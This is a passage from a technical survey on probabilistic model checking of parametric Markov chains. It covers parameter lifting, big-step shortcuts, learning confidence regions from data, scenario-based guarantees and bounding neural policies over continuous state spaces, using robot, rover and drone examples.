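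The lower limit of 0 lets the transition vanish, which standard lifting also forbids. Generalized lifting therefore starts with the merging step described earlier for interval chains, which combines each group of states in which the chain could remain forever. From the merged state, the chain can take any exit or a new move to a sink that represents never leaving, whichever is worst. The Bellman equation then has a single solution, which is the exact worst case of the interval chain.

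That worst case can still be far from the true one. For example, the robot that slides back from the ledge to the path falls with probability pq/(1+p) when p is below 1 and 0 when p = 1, so this probability stays below 0.35 if q is at most 0.7. But if p can go up to 1, the interval chain can combine a slip probability of 1 on the path with a slightly lower one on the ledge. The robot then keeps returning to the ledge until it reaches the edge, and it falls with probability 0.7. Splitting does not help, because every piece that includes p = 1 allows this combination, however narrow the piece is.

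Something similar may have happened in the experiments. With parameters between 0 and 1, the analysis of a small model of an anonymous communication protocol ran out of memory even at an easy threshold. With parameters between 0.000001 and 0.999999, the same task took less than a tenth of a second. If an engineer can rule out the extreme values, leaving them out of the region is safer.

Vanishing transitions are useful when a parameter represents a design choice and can only be 0 or 1. Heck and colleagues verified a family of 65,536 power-management controllers defined by 16 such parameters. Two other parameters, the probabilities of starting and continuing to send packets, ranged over intervals. Generalized lifting proved the requirement for the whole family in 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking every controller separately. It used 128 pieces, and in 90 of them one calculation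 covered several controllers.

### Shortcuts along a single parameter

The big-step transformation looks for stretches of the chain in which only one parameter occurs. It replaces each stretch with direct moves, called shortcuts, from its first state to its exits. To find their probabilities, it works forward through the stretch and adds up the ways of reaching each state. For the robot, starting on the path:

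- The ledge has probability p.
- The edge has probability p(1−p), and the stretch ends there because the next move depends on q.
- Safe ground has probability (1−p) + p², since the robot can get there from the path or from the ledge.

The path now leads straight to the edge with a probability in [0.21, 0.25], so the upper bound on the probability of falling is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is the true maximum. A single pass proves that this probability is at most 20%, whereas ordinary lifting had to split the region into four pieces to do so. The same pass also proves the exact limit of 17.5%, which ordinary lifting could not prove however many times it split the region.

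Shortcuts help even more with longer sequences. For the robot that falls after five pairs of a slip and a full step, one shortcut gives the exact maximum of 0.25⁵, while splitting took 32 slices to get within 10% of it. Shortcuts can also merge the copies of a state that an automaton creates. For the robot that crosses the same slippery square twice, this lowers the bound from 0.42 to the true value of 0.25.

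A shortcut is a limited form of state elimination. It involves only one parameter and no loops, so its probabilities are polynomials in one variable. The ranges of these polynomials are much easier to bound than the range of a full solution function.

The idea comes partly from research on probabilistic programs. Cheng, Millstein and colleagues (2021) use *flip-hoisting* to replace two random choices that have the same parameter with a single earlier choice, provided that this does not change the distribution of the program's results. This would be a mistake for the robot, because a robot that slipped on the path would then always slip on the ledge as well, and it would never fall. The two slips have the same probability, but one can happen without the other, so a shortcut multiplies the probabilities.

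### Grouping alternatives

Shortcuts can also merge uses of a parameter on alternative branches. Heck and colleagues describe a commuter who cycles with probability p and otherwise takes a bus that is late 60% of the time. Cycling gets the commuter to work on time only if the wind is favourable, which we assume happens half of the time. The original chain samples the wind first, so p occurs in two states, one for each wind direction.

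If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval chain gives a minimum probability of 0.2 for arriving on time. The bound is this low because the chain allows the commuter to take the bus when the wind is favourable and cycle when it is unfavourable. The true minimum is 0.4, which occurs when the commuter always takes the bus.

A shortcut from the start leads to three outcomes: a punctual bike ride with probability p/2, a late bike ride with probability p/2, and the bus with probability 1−p. The bound is still 0.2, because the interval chain allows every bike ride to be late. If the two kinds of ride are grouped behind a helper state, the chain draws the vehicle before the wind, and the bound is exactly 0.4. The same step brings the bound back to 0.5 in the earlier example with p/2, p/2 and 1−p.

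The helper state may also start a new stretch that uses only q. The algorithm therefore alternates between shortcuts and grouping until it finds nothing more to merge.

### Can rewriting make a bound worse?

Heck and colleagues state as a theorem that the transformation never loosens a bound, whatever the region. This is easy to see when a stretch has only two exits, like the robot's, because one number determines the probabilities of both. The highest and lowest values of that number each come from an actual value of p, which the original interval chain also allows, so the original chain's worst case is at least as bad.

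With more exits, a shortcut can remove a loss across states but add one within its starting state. Suppose a robot turns left or right with probability 1/2 each and then slips with probability p. The four outcomes are different states, and both on the left lead to a fall while both on the right lead to safety. The robot therefore falls with probability 0.5 whatever p is, and the original interval chain gives exactly this value.

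With p in [0.3, 0.6], a shortcut gives each slip the interval [0.15, 0.3] and each full step the interval [0.2, 0.35]. In the worst case, the left now has probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. Grouping the two slips together and the two full steps together brings the bound back to 0.5.

Grouping does not always undo this loss of precision, though. As Heck and colleagues define it, grouping combines only transitions whose probabilities are constant multiples of the same expression. Suppose a slip on the right leads to another slippery square, and every path still ends on safe ground. The outcomes there have probabilities p²/2 and p(1−p)/2, neither of which is a constant multiple of the p/2 on the left, and the bound is 0.575. The theorem therefore has exceptions, which may explain why the number of pieces rose slightly in a few experiments, for instance from 15,697 to 15,817 on a grid model.

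The bound is still sound in these cases, because the rewritten chain has the same failure probability as the original at every value of p. An engineer can compute the bound for both chains and use the lower one.

Changing the order of different parameters is riskier, and the algorithm never does it. Consider a chain that fails if two events, with probabilities p and q, either both happen or both fail to happen. The probability of this is pq + (1−p)(1−q). Let p lie in [0.1, 0.5] and q in [0.6, 0.7]. These are the bounds for the two possible orders:

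| Order | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| p first, then q | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| q first, then p | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| True range | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Whichever parameter is drawn second occurs in two states and can take a different value in each. This loosens the bounds more when its interval is wide, so it is better to draw the parameter with the wider interval first, which here is p. Heck and colleagues report the same bounds for a pair of equivalent chains. As future work, they suggest computing bounds for several versions of a chain and combining them.

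### Dependencies that remain

Shortcuts cannot cover a loop. If the robot can slide back from the ledge to the path, the two states that share p lie on a loop, so the algorithm does not change them. The bound for p in [0.3, 0.6] stays at 0.359, although the true maximum is 0.2625.

An engineer could get a tighter bound here by removing the ledge by hand, as in state elimination. The path would then lead to the edge with probability p(1−p), back to itself with probability p², and to safe ground with probability 1−p. Generalized lifting gives a bound of 0.269 for this chain, which proves the 30% limit in one pass.

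A dependency also remains if another parameter occurs between two uses of the same parameter. In the file transfer model from Storm's documentation, a message crosses one channel and its acknowledgement crosses the other. After a successful message, the second channel's reliability therefore occurs before the first channel's occurs again.

van de Glind and colleagues go in the opposite direction and avoid products such as p(1−p). If a sequence of random moves would use the same parameter twice, they introduce an auxiliary parameter for one of the uses. The worst case then lies at a corner of the region again, so standard lifting works. This discards the dependency between the two uses, and only splitting can recover it.

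### How much it helps in practice

Heck and colleagues implemented both methods in the model checker Storm and gave each run 60 minutes and 32 GB of memory. To make the tasks difficult, they first searched for the worst parameter values with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that makes the result worse. They then set the threshold slightly beyond the worst value they had found. These are some of their results for generalized lifting with and without the big-step transformation, for thresholds within 0.01% of that value:

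| Model | Parameters | Pieces without / with | Time without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| nrp | 100 | Out of memory / 1 | – / 1 s |
| refuel | 18 | 169,761 / 1 | 18 s / 0.02 s |
| Token ring | 1 | 6,457 / 2,559 | 368 s / 240 s |
| Circuit of unreliable gates | 2 | 361 / 57 | 6 s / 2,151 s |
| maze2 | 15 | 4,319,969 / 4,319,889 | 547 s / 630 s |
| File transfer | 4 | 7,034,485 / 7,034,485 | 1,831 s / 1,774 s |

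The nrp result is the most striking. Without the transformation, even a version with five parameters ran out of memory when the threshold was 0.01% away from the worst value, and it needed up to 1.2 million pieces when the threshold was 10% away. With the transformation, a version with 100 parameters needed only one piece.

However, nrp, refuel and maze2 come from planning problems in which a controller sees only part of the state. Their parameters are the probabilities with which the controller chooses actions, not unknown features of the environment. An environment parameter such as a slip probability may appear in a chain in a very different pattern.

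The circuit shows that fewer pieces do not always save time. Its shortcuts have very long polynomials, one with 397 terms, and creating and bounding them took far longer than splitting would have. A larger version of the circuit, with at least 250,000 states, took about a minute without the transformation but exceeded the 60-minute limit with it. For the file transfer, where the parameters alternate, the transformation did not reduce the number of pieces.

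In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) judge that the best symbolic tools rarely scale beyond dozens of parameters. They propose a search for the best or worst parameter values that needs less computation, because it estimates the gradient from simulated runs without building the whole chain. For each run that ends in the target, the method adds up the derivatives of the logarithms of the transition probabilities. For the robot, a run that ends in a fall contributes 1/p − 1/(1−p) to the estimate for p. This is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it, so the search moves towards p = 0.5, the most dangerous surface. The search can refute a certificate by finding a violation, but it cannot prove that none exists.

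Storm 1.12.0, announced in March 2026, can verify interval Markov chains and improves the verification of parametric models (Storm, 2026). The announcement does not mention generalized lifting by name.

### A policy that slips in thousands of states

We can only infer how well these methods would work on the induced chain of a trained neural policy. If the only unknown is a slip probability p that recurs in thousands of states, no other parameter can interrupt a shortcut, and splitting only has to divide a single interval. Loops are the main obstacle. If a robot can slide back to squares it has already visited, much of its chain contains loops, and shortcuts can merge only the stretches between them.

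The token ring is the closest benchmark, since it has loops, one parameter and tens of thousands of states. The transformation reduced the number of pieces by a factor of 2.5 and the running time by about a third. A gain of this size seems more realistic for such a policy than the result for nrp.

When runs have a time limit, a step counter in the state removes all loops. A single shortcut could then cover the entire run and give an exact bound on the probability of failure. But the polynomial for a run of 200 steps could have degree 200, and the results for the circuit suggest that computing and bounding it might take longer than splitting. Shortcuts that each cover perhaps ten steps might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody seems to have tested this on a learned policy.

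If the wind's strength is also unknown and matters at every step, the two parameters alternate as in the file transfer. The transformation would then merge little, and tightening the bounds would again depend mostly on splitting the parameter region, now in two dimensions.

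## How do data become a guarantee about the parameters?

So far, the limits on the robot's p and q have been assumptions. In practice, an engineer must derive them from observations, and an unlucky sample can produce limits that exclude the true value. A guarantee based on data therefore contains two probabilities. In the statement "with 95% confidence, the robot falls with probability at most 20%", the 20% is a bound on the robot's chance of falling, while the 95% means that the procedure behind the statement produces a false one at most 5% of the time, whatever the true surface is.

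### One interval for each transition

Interval learning estimates each transition probability separately. The engineer counts how often the agent took an action in a state and how often this led to each successor state. The second count divided by the first is the estimate, and a confidence interval around it accounts for sampling error.

After n trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends √(ln(2/γ) / (2n)) to either side of the observed share, where γ is the tolerated probability that the interval misses the true value. This interval is easier to compute by hand than intervals designed for counts, but those can be much narrower. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, by Schnitzer and colleagues, uses one of them, the Wilson score interval.

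All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the allowed error probability is divided among them. If the whole model may be wrong with probability at most δ and has m unknown transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability at most γ = δ/m. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most the sum of these limits, which is δ.

Dividing the budget widens the intervals only modestly, because γ appears inside a logarithm. With a budget of 0.1% and 9.6 million transitions, each Hoeffding interval is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be with the whole budget. Sparse data have a larger effect. An interval for a transition with four trials is ten times as wide as one for a transition with 400, and an untried action gets the interval from 0 to 1.

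Suppose an engineer tests the robot 400 times each on the path, on the ledge and at the edge. It slips 180 times on the path and 180 on the ledge, and a gust pushes it off the edge 260 times. The chain has six transitions, so with a budget of 5% each interval extends 0.083 to either side of the observed frequency. The highest probability of falling in this interval chain is 0.533 × 0.633 × 0.733, or 24.7%.

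### Pooling the counts

The engineer knows that the surface is the same on the path and the ledge but has not yet used this knowledge. Parameter tying uses it by pooling the counts of all transitions with the same expression. The robot's slips in both places then count as 360 slips in 800 trials of a single experiment. Each expression also gets a larger share of the budget, because the engineer divides it among the four expressions p, 1−p, q and 1−q instead of six transitions. The interval for p now extends 0.056 to either side, and the bound on the probability of falling drops to 22.4%.

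This is still an interval chain, so its worst case combines a slip probability of 0.506 on the path with one of 0.394 on the ledge. Region verification, which uses one value of p throughout, gives a bound of 0.25 × 0.730, or 18.2%. Only this last bound is low enough to prove that the robot falls with probability below 20%. Because the parameter is shared, pooling the data lowered the bound by 2.3 percentage points, and requiring a single value of p during verification lowered it by another 4.2.

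Tying can also improve a policy without new experiments. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) starts from a fixed data set produced by an existing policy, for example in a hospital where experimenting would be dangerous. The new policy must, with high confidence, be at most slightly worse than the old one. A standard method achieves this by changing the old policy's behaviour only for actions with enough samples.

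On the frozen lake, one slip probability applies to every square. Suppose the method needs 100 samples of an action on a square before it can change the probability that the policy takes that action there, and the data set contains 20 for each of ten squares. Without tying, the method can't change that probability on any of them. If all ten squares have the same transition expressions, tying pools their samples, so each square has 200 and the method can change the probability on all ten. The proof of the guarantee stays the same because pooling only merges identical experiments.

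Engelen and colleagues pool two actions only if all their transition expressions match. This is stricter than pooling individual expressions, but it ensures that the estimated probabilities still add up to 1. They also remove actions that no optimal policy would take. To find these, they replace chance with an imaginary player who always picks the best or the worst successor, which bounds what an action can achieve without requiring any data. Another version needs more computation and uses a solver to analyze the polynomials themselves. In their experiments, these techniques made the standard method several orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

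### From intervals to a confidence region

Tying does not help if the expressions are related but not identical. The Mars rover from the first section gets a message through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the coefficients v₁ and v₂ depend on its position. Sending messages from positions with different coefficients amounts to running different experiments, so the engineer cannot pool their counts, even though both contain information about the same two channels.

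In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues combine this information through the parameters. They first pool identical expressions and compute an interval [l, u] for each remaining one. Each interval then becomes a constraint on the unknown reliabilities:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

The parameter values that satisfy all these constraints form the confidence region. The true parameters satisfy every constraint whenever every interval contains its true probability, so the region contains them with confidence at least 1−δ. An empty region is evidence that the assumed model is wrong.

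The guarantee covers all policies at once, because it depends only on whether the intervals are correct. An engineer can therefore use the same data to choose a policy and to certify it.

### Two channels and three constraints

Suppose the rover has sent messages from three places. Only channel 1 works at place A, and only channel 2 works at place B. At place C, the success probability is the average of the two channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. The rover has sent few messages from A and B, so the intervals for θ₁ and θ₂ are both [0.5, 0.9]. It has sent many from C, so the interval for the average is [0.6, 0.65].

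The constraint from C keeps θ₁ + θ₂ between 1.2 and 1.3. Each channel has a reliability of at least 0.5, so neither can have a reliability above 0.8. The confidence region is a narrow strip with corners at (0.5, 0.7), (0.5, 0.8), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5).

The region also bounds the success probability at a place D that the rover has never visited, where this probability is θ₁/4 + 3θ₂/4. Interval learning has no data for D, so it allows any probability from 0 to 1. Within the strip, the probability lies between 0.55 and 0.725.

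As with boxes, finding the exact worst case over such a region is hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the region's set of possible models in one of three ways, each of which makes the uncertainty rectangular:

- **Local projection** lets an imaginary opponent choose a different point of the confidence region for each state and action. This requires solving a linear program for each of them in every round of value iteration, or listing the region's corners in advance.
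- **Expression-wise projection** computes the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region and uses them as intervals. This takes two linear programs per expression, after which the model is an ordinary interval model.
- **Parameter-wise projection** computes the range of each parameter, which gives the smallest box around the region, and then evaluates every expression over that box. This takes only two linear programs per parameter.

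Here are the last two for the rover:

| Place | Expression | Interval from data | Expression-wise | Parameter-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | θ₁ | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.5, 0.8] |
| B | θ₂ | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.5, 0.8] |
| C | (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 | [0.6, 0.65] | [0.6, 0.65] | [0.5, 0.8] |
| D | θ₁/4 + 3θ₂/4 | [0, 1] | [0.55, 0.725] | [0.5, 0.8] |

The parameter-wise interval at C is wider than the one from the data because the box contains points such as (0.5, 0.5), which the measurements at C rule out. An engineer can fix this by intersecting the new intervals with the original ones.

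Schnitzer and colleagues prove that local projection always allows every model in the confidence region, expression-wise projection allows every model that local projection does, and the original intervals allow every model that expression-wise projection does. Parameter-wise projection also allows every model that expression-wise projection does, but it may be tighter or looser than the original intervals. Since all these sets contain the models in the confidence region, their bounds are all sound with the same confidence.

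None of the three projections keeps the dependency between states. Suppose the rover must send one message from A and another from B, and the mission succeeds only if both arrive. The probability of success is θ₁θ₂, which is at least 0.35 in the strip. With any of the projections, the opponent can choose a reliability of 0.5 at both A and B, which gives 0.25. The original intervals also give 0.25, so after projection the measurements from C do not improve the bound for this mission.

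Parameter lifting works on boxes, so it would not solve this by itself. The smallest box around the strip contains the point (0.5, 0.5), so the bound for the box stays at 0.25 or below no matter how finely the tool splits the box. The tool would also have to discard the pieces that violate the constraint from C.

### Products of parameters

The constraints above are linear, which is why linear programs are enough. If an expression contains a product such as θ₁θ₂, Schnitzer and colleagues replace the product with a new variable z and add four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then z = xy satisfies

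- z ≥ cx + ay − ac
- z ≥ dx + by − bd
- z ≤ cx + by − bc
- z ≤ dx + ay − ad.

For longer products, the method applies the same step repeatedly. The inequalities allow some incorrect values of z as well as the correct one, so the region becomes larger but remains sound. For instance, when both reliabilities lie in [0.5, 0.8], the inequalities only place the product of 0.6 and 0.6, which is 0.36, between 0.35 and 0.38. Narrower ranges for x and y give tighter inequalities, which may narrow the ranges further, so the method repeats the calculation until the ranges stop narrowing.

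If an engineer merges the steps for the rover's two messages into a single transition with probability θ₁θ₂, the first of these inequalities becomes z ≥ 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂) − 0.25. Since θ₁ + θ₂ is at least 1.2, z is at least 0.35. Expression-wise projection then gives the true minimum, because the two parameters no longer occur in separate states.

### How much the confidence region helps

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated problems with a confidence of 0.999. For each problem, they sampled 100,000 trajectories with random actions. They then computed the lowest and highest value that the data allow for one particular policy, the one that is optimal in the true model. These are some of the results:

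| Problem | States | Intervals with tying | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, probability of success | 191,868 | [0, 0.797] | [0.177, 0.833] | [0.488, 0.515] | Over 2 hours |
| Aircraft, probability of avoiding a collision and reaching the goal | 294,458 | [0.628, 0.920] | [0.550, 0.928] | [0.754, 0.850] | [0.769, 0.838] |
| Betting game, expected coins after 100 rounds | 52,000 | [16.5, 162] | [41.8, 47.7] | [41.8, 47.7] | [41.8, 47.7] |
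| Customer engagement, expected cost | 1,994 | [38.4, 49.3] | [16.6, 5,422] | [39.8, 45.0] | [39.8, 45.0] |

The difference is largest for the Mars rover. Interval learning cannot guarantee any chance of success, even though it already pools identical expressions. From the same data, expression-wise projection guarantees a 48.8% chance and leaves an uncertainty of less than three percentage points. The model has 643 different expressions but only six parameters. Randomly chosen actions probably seldom take the rover to distant positions, so most of the information about those positions must come from data collected at other positions.

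On this rover model, expression-wise projection took 115 seconds in total, modestly longer than the 92 seconds for plain intervals. Local projection exceeded the two-hour limit on all three sizes of the rover problem. It finished on the largest aircraft model, but took 74 minutes instead of 15 and improved the guarantee only from 0.754 to 0.769. In the betting game, which has two parameters, listing the corners made local projection faster than expression-wise projection.

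Parameter-wise projection was much less reliable. In the engagement problem, which models how a customer responds to advertising, it raised the upper bound on the cost from 49.3 to 5,422. The parameters are the shares of five customer types, which must add up to 1, and a box does not enforce this constraint.

An older approach fits the parameters by least squares and uses an ellipsoid around the estimate as the confidence region. With expression-wise projection, this approach gave [0.476, 0.525] for the smallest rover model, slightly wider than the result above. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that their constraints are consistently tighter, but the ellipsoid gave the narrower result, [0.768, 0.844], on the largest aircraft model.

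In a separate experiment, the learner chose where to collect more data by following the policy that would be best if all remaining uncertainty turned out in its favour. It updated the model whenever the number of samples for some action had doubled. Local projection reached the same guarantee as plain intervals with up to ten times fewer trajectories, and expression-wise projection did almost as well.

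Schnitzer and colleagues solved only models with rectangular sets, so the opponent could always choose different parameter values in different states. The gains in the table therefore come mainly from sharing data between transitions. Local projection also keeps dependencies within a state, but no method in the table requires each parameter to have the same value in every state. That requirement lowered the robot's bound from 22.4% to 18.2%.

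A natural next step would be to fix the policy, build the Markov chain it induces, and use parameter lifting to verify that chain over the confidence region. The experiments do not show how much this would help. It could make little difference for the smallest rover, where the remaining interval is only 0.027 wide, but it might matter for the largest aircraft model.

### When every day brings new parameters

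A confidence region is suitable if the parameters have one true value. But the drone in the windy valley faces different weather every day, so even an accurate estimate of today's wind does not determine tomorrow's. In that case, the operators want to know the share of days on which a policy performs well.

Schnitzer and colleagues estimate this share from sampled environments, each of which is one day's weather. They do not assume that anyone knows the distribution of the weather, or even the transition probabilities on the sampled days. Their procedure is as follows:

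1. Sample a number of environments independently and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set.
3. In each verification environment, record trajectories, learn an interval model and compute the lowest success probability the policy can have in that model.
4. Take the lowest of these results as the guaranteed performance.

The two sets must be separate because training adapts the policy to the environments used in training. A confidence region doesn't need this separation.

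The guarantee comes from the scenario approach, which draws conclusions about unseen cases from random samples. It uses the same reasoning as the simulation guarantee in the first section. If the engineer knew the policy's exact performance in N sampled environments, they could say with confidence 1 − (1−ε)^N that the policy does worse than its worst sampled result in at most a fraction ε of all environments. With 300 environments and 99% confidence, ε is about 1.5%.

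In reality, the engineer has only lower bounds on the performance, and each of them may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.01% per environment. For 300 environments, this guarantees only with probability 97% that all the bounds are correct, which is less than the required 99%. They therefore allow for a few incorrect bounds without knowing which ones, which makes ε larger. For 300 environments, they report an ε of 2.7%.

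The 2.7% in the drone's guarantee from the second section is the bound on ε. When the drone's policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its success probability was below the guaranteed 0.71 in 0.3% of them. On the other five problems, the policies fell short of their guarantees in between 0.2% and 0.5% of new environments, so the bound on ε was conservative on all six problems.

A few terrible days can make the guaranteed performance very low. The operators may therefore ignore the k worst environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the share of days it does not cover. With 300 environments, the bound on this share is 5.2% if they ignore five and 7.5% if they ignore ten. For the drone, the shares in the new environments were 2.3% and 5.7%.

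The method does not depend on how the policy was trained. Schnitzer and colleagues certified policies computed from interval models and policies from a form of reinforcement learning that maximises performance in the worst training environment. For the drone, the guarantee was 0.71 for the interval-model policy and 0.67 for the reinforcement-learning policy. For a vehicle that communicates over two unreliable channels, the guarantees were 0.78 and 0.0002, and verification clearly showed that the reinforcement learning had failed.

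Sampling whole environments keeps every dependency between transitions. On any sampled day, the same weather affects the whole valley, so a storm in one place and calm in another enter the calculation together only if that combination really occurs. The interval model for a single day discards dependencies, but this hardly matters because up to a million trajectories per environment make its intervals very narrow. For the drone, the true worst performance in the sampled environments was 0.7110, and the certified value was 0.7100.

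The number of parameters does not matter either. The drone problem has 15, so halving the range of each would split the parameter space into 32,768 pieces for parameter lifting to check, while the scenario approach used 300 verification environments. However, the guarantee leaves up to 2.7% of environments uncovered and does not show which ones.

### Approximating the solution function

Samples can also replace an exact calculation when the model is known and only the parameters vary. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw random instantiations from a region, check each one with an ordinary model checker, and draw conclusions about the rest of the region. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with confidence 1−η, a statement holds for all but a share ε of the region.

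Their simplest check takes the highest value in the sample as an upper bound. In their example, a cloud service tries to recover failed requests, and two parameters determine how likely it is to succeed. For ε = η = 5%, their formula requires 200 samples, although the calculation used for the drone shows that 59 are enough for a single bound like this one. The highest probability in the sample was 0.856, but the true maximum, in a corner of the region, is about 0.859. A threshold of 0.857 would therefore have passed the check even though the probability exceeds it near that corner.

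Chi and colleagues can also approximate the entire solution function by a polynomial of low degree. They choose its coefficients with a linear program that makes the largest error λ on the sampled points as small as possible. The number of samples has to be at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m),

where m is the number of coefficients plus one. With ε = η = 5%, a linear approximation for one fixed policy of the cloud service required 280 samples and had an error of 0.090. A quadratic one required 400 samples and had an error of 0.034. These errors apply to at least 95% of the region, with 95% confidence. Elsewhere, the approximation may be further off.

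The result is a short formula that is easy to plot or optimise, even if the exact solution function would have thousands of terms. If the model is too large for a model checker or exists only as a simulator, simulated runs can supply the values. The errors and the uncovered shares then both add up. Estimating one value to within 0.01 with an error probability of 1% takes about 26,500 runs, so 400 sampled points would need more than ten million runs.

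### Searching for the worst parameters

To find the worst instantiation, Chi and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm called DIRECT. It evaluates the function at the centre of the region, divides the region into three boxes along its longest side, and evaluates their centres. It then continues with boxes that have a high value at the centre or are still large. Every evaluation uses a single instantiation, so no dependency is lost.

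This search can also prove a bound for the whole region if we know that the function's slope never exceeds some number L. The value anywhere in a box is then at most the value at the centre plus L times the distance from the centre to a corner. For the robot, the slope is at most 0.35. After one division there are three boxes, with centres at p = 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 and q = 0.65. The highest value at a centre is 0.161 and the distance to a corner is 0.071, so the probability of falling is at most 0.186. Checking three ordinary chains therefore certifies the 20% threshold for the original region.

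It is hard to find a slope limit that is certain to hold. The largest slope between sampled points may be too low, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. For chains with linear transition probabilities, Chi and colleagues propose the number of states times the largest coefficient of a parameter. This limit can fail if the chain has loops, so a certificate that relies on it could be false. Consider a robot that falls with probability p at each step, reaches safety with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually falls with probability p/(p + 0.001). When p rises from 0.001 to 0.002, this probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a slope of about 167. The chain has three states and the largest coefficient is 1, so the proposed limit is only 3.

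Chi and colleagues tested the DIRECT search on 2,997 benchmarks against an optimiser that uses only random samples. DIRECT solved fewer benchmarks, but on those both solved, it was usually faster and often found a slightly better value.

DIRECT can also search the polynomial approximation, which is much faster to evaluate than the model. The error bound then grows by 2λ and holds only if the approximation is accurate at both the true worst point and the point the search returns. Chi and colleagues point out that the PAC guarantee does not ensure this. It applies to a randomly drawn point, and the worst point may lie in the part of the region where the approximation fails. An engineer who needs a bound for every surface in the region would have to verify the area around the worst point separately.

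## What can be certified when the state space is continuous?

So far, the robot could only be in a few places, such as the path or the ledge. A real robot's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states, and an engineer cannot run its neural network in each of them. Model checkers also need a finite model. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) notes that questions about continuous random processes are often related to undecidable problems.

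Certification is easy when the robot can reach only finitely many states. This is the case if it starts in an exactly known state, each step has finitely many outcomes, and the number of steps is limited. With three possible outcomes per step and six steps, it can reach at most 1,093 states. But *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) points out that a certificate normally has to cover a range of starting states, which already contains infinitely many. The usual solution is to group the states into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state.

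### Why cells have intervals even if nothing is unknown

Suppose a policy controls a car that is following another car, and the probability that it accelerates rises from 0.2 at a gap of 5 metres to 0.4 at 6 metres. A cell that contains all gaps from 5 to 6 metres then has an interval of acceleration probabilities, [0.2, 0.4], rather than a single probability.

The next state varies too. If the gap grows by half a metre, it ends up between 5.5 and 6.5 metres, which may be in either of two cells. Which cell it is depends on where in the first cell the car was, and the model no longer contains this information.

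In the worst case, therefore, an imaginary opponent can move the car anywhere within its cell before every step. A similar loss occurs in an interval chain, where the slip probability can differ between the path and the ledge, but here it occurs even if the engineer knows the dynamics exactly.

### Bounding a neural policy cell by cell

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 paper by Bacci and Parker, applies this idea to neural policies that choose their actions at random. The environment is known and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The method doesn't use a fixed grid but creates cells as it needs them:

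1. Start with a cell that contains all starting states.
2. Split it into pieces until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen limit φ within a piece.
3. For each piece and each action, compute a new cell that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat this for the new cells until the step limit.

The result is an interval MDP. In each cell, the opponent picks one of the pieces and then any action probabilities within that piece's intervals. An extension of the model checker PRISM computes the highest probability of failure the opponent can achieve.

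The cells are template polyhedra, shapes whose sides all face directions from a fixed list. The simplest are rectangles, which bound each variable separately. Octagons also bound sums and differences of two variables, such as the distance between two cars.

To bound the action probabilities, the method has to analyse the inside of the network. The network gives each action a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

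probability of action j = e^(zⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

Each hidden neuron outputs its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise. A mixed-integer linear program can describe this with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, because everything else in the network up to the scores is linear. Solving two such programs per action gives its highest and lowest score in the piece. The highest possible probability of an action then combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of all the others. (The printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score for the others, which does not always give a valid bound and is probably a misprint.)

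This step also discards a dependency. If the score for accelerating rises steadily from 0 to 1 across a piece while the score for braking rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, the probability of accelerating lies between 0.50 and 0.62. Combining the extreme scores gives the wider interval [0.38, 0.73] because it ignores that both scores rise together. With only two actions, bounding the difference between the scores would avoid this loss of precision.

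Splitting the pieces narrows the intervals. The tool samples 1,000 points in a piece and makes the cut that best separates high from low action probabilities. If the sampled probabilities already vary by more than φ, it splits the piece without solving any programs, which saves time.

### Why the bound is sound

By the soundness theorem, the probability of failing within k steps from any state in a cell is at most the highest such probability from that cell in the interval MDP.

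This holds because one possible opponent copies the real system. At every step, this opponent picks the piece that contains the real state and uses the policy's real action probabilities there, which the intervals allow. Each action leads to a cell that contains the real next state, and a cell counts as a failure if it contains even one failure state. This opponent therefore achieves at least the real failure probability, and so does the worst opponent.

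The theorem gives no lower bound, and in the experiments the upper bound was sometimes very loose. Bacci and Parker trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons for three problems. One policy has to keep a ball bouncing, one must not hit the car ahead, and one has to keep a pole nearly upright. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Steps | Cells | Limit φ | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
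|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
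| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

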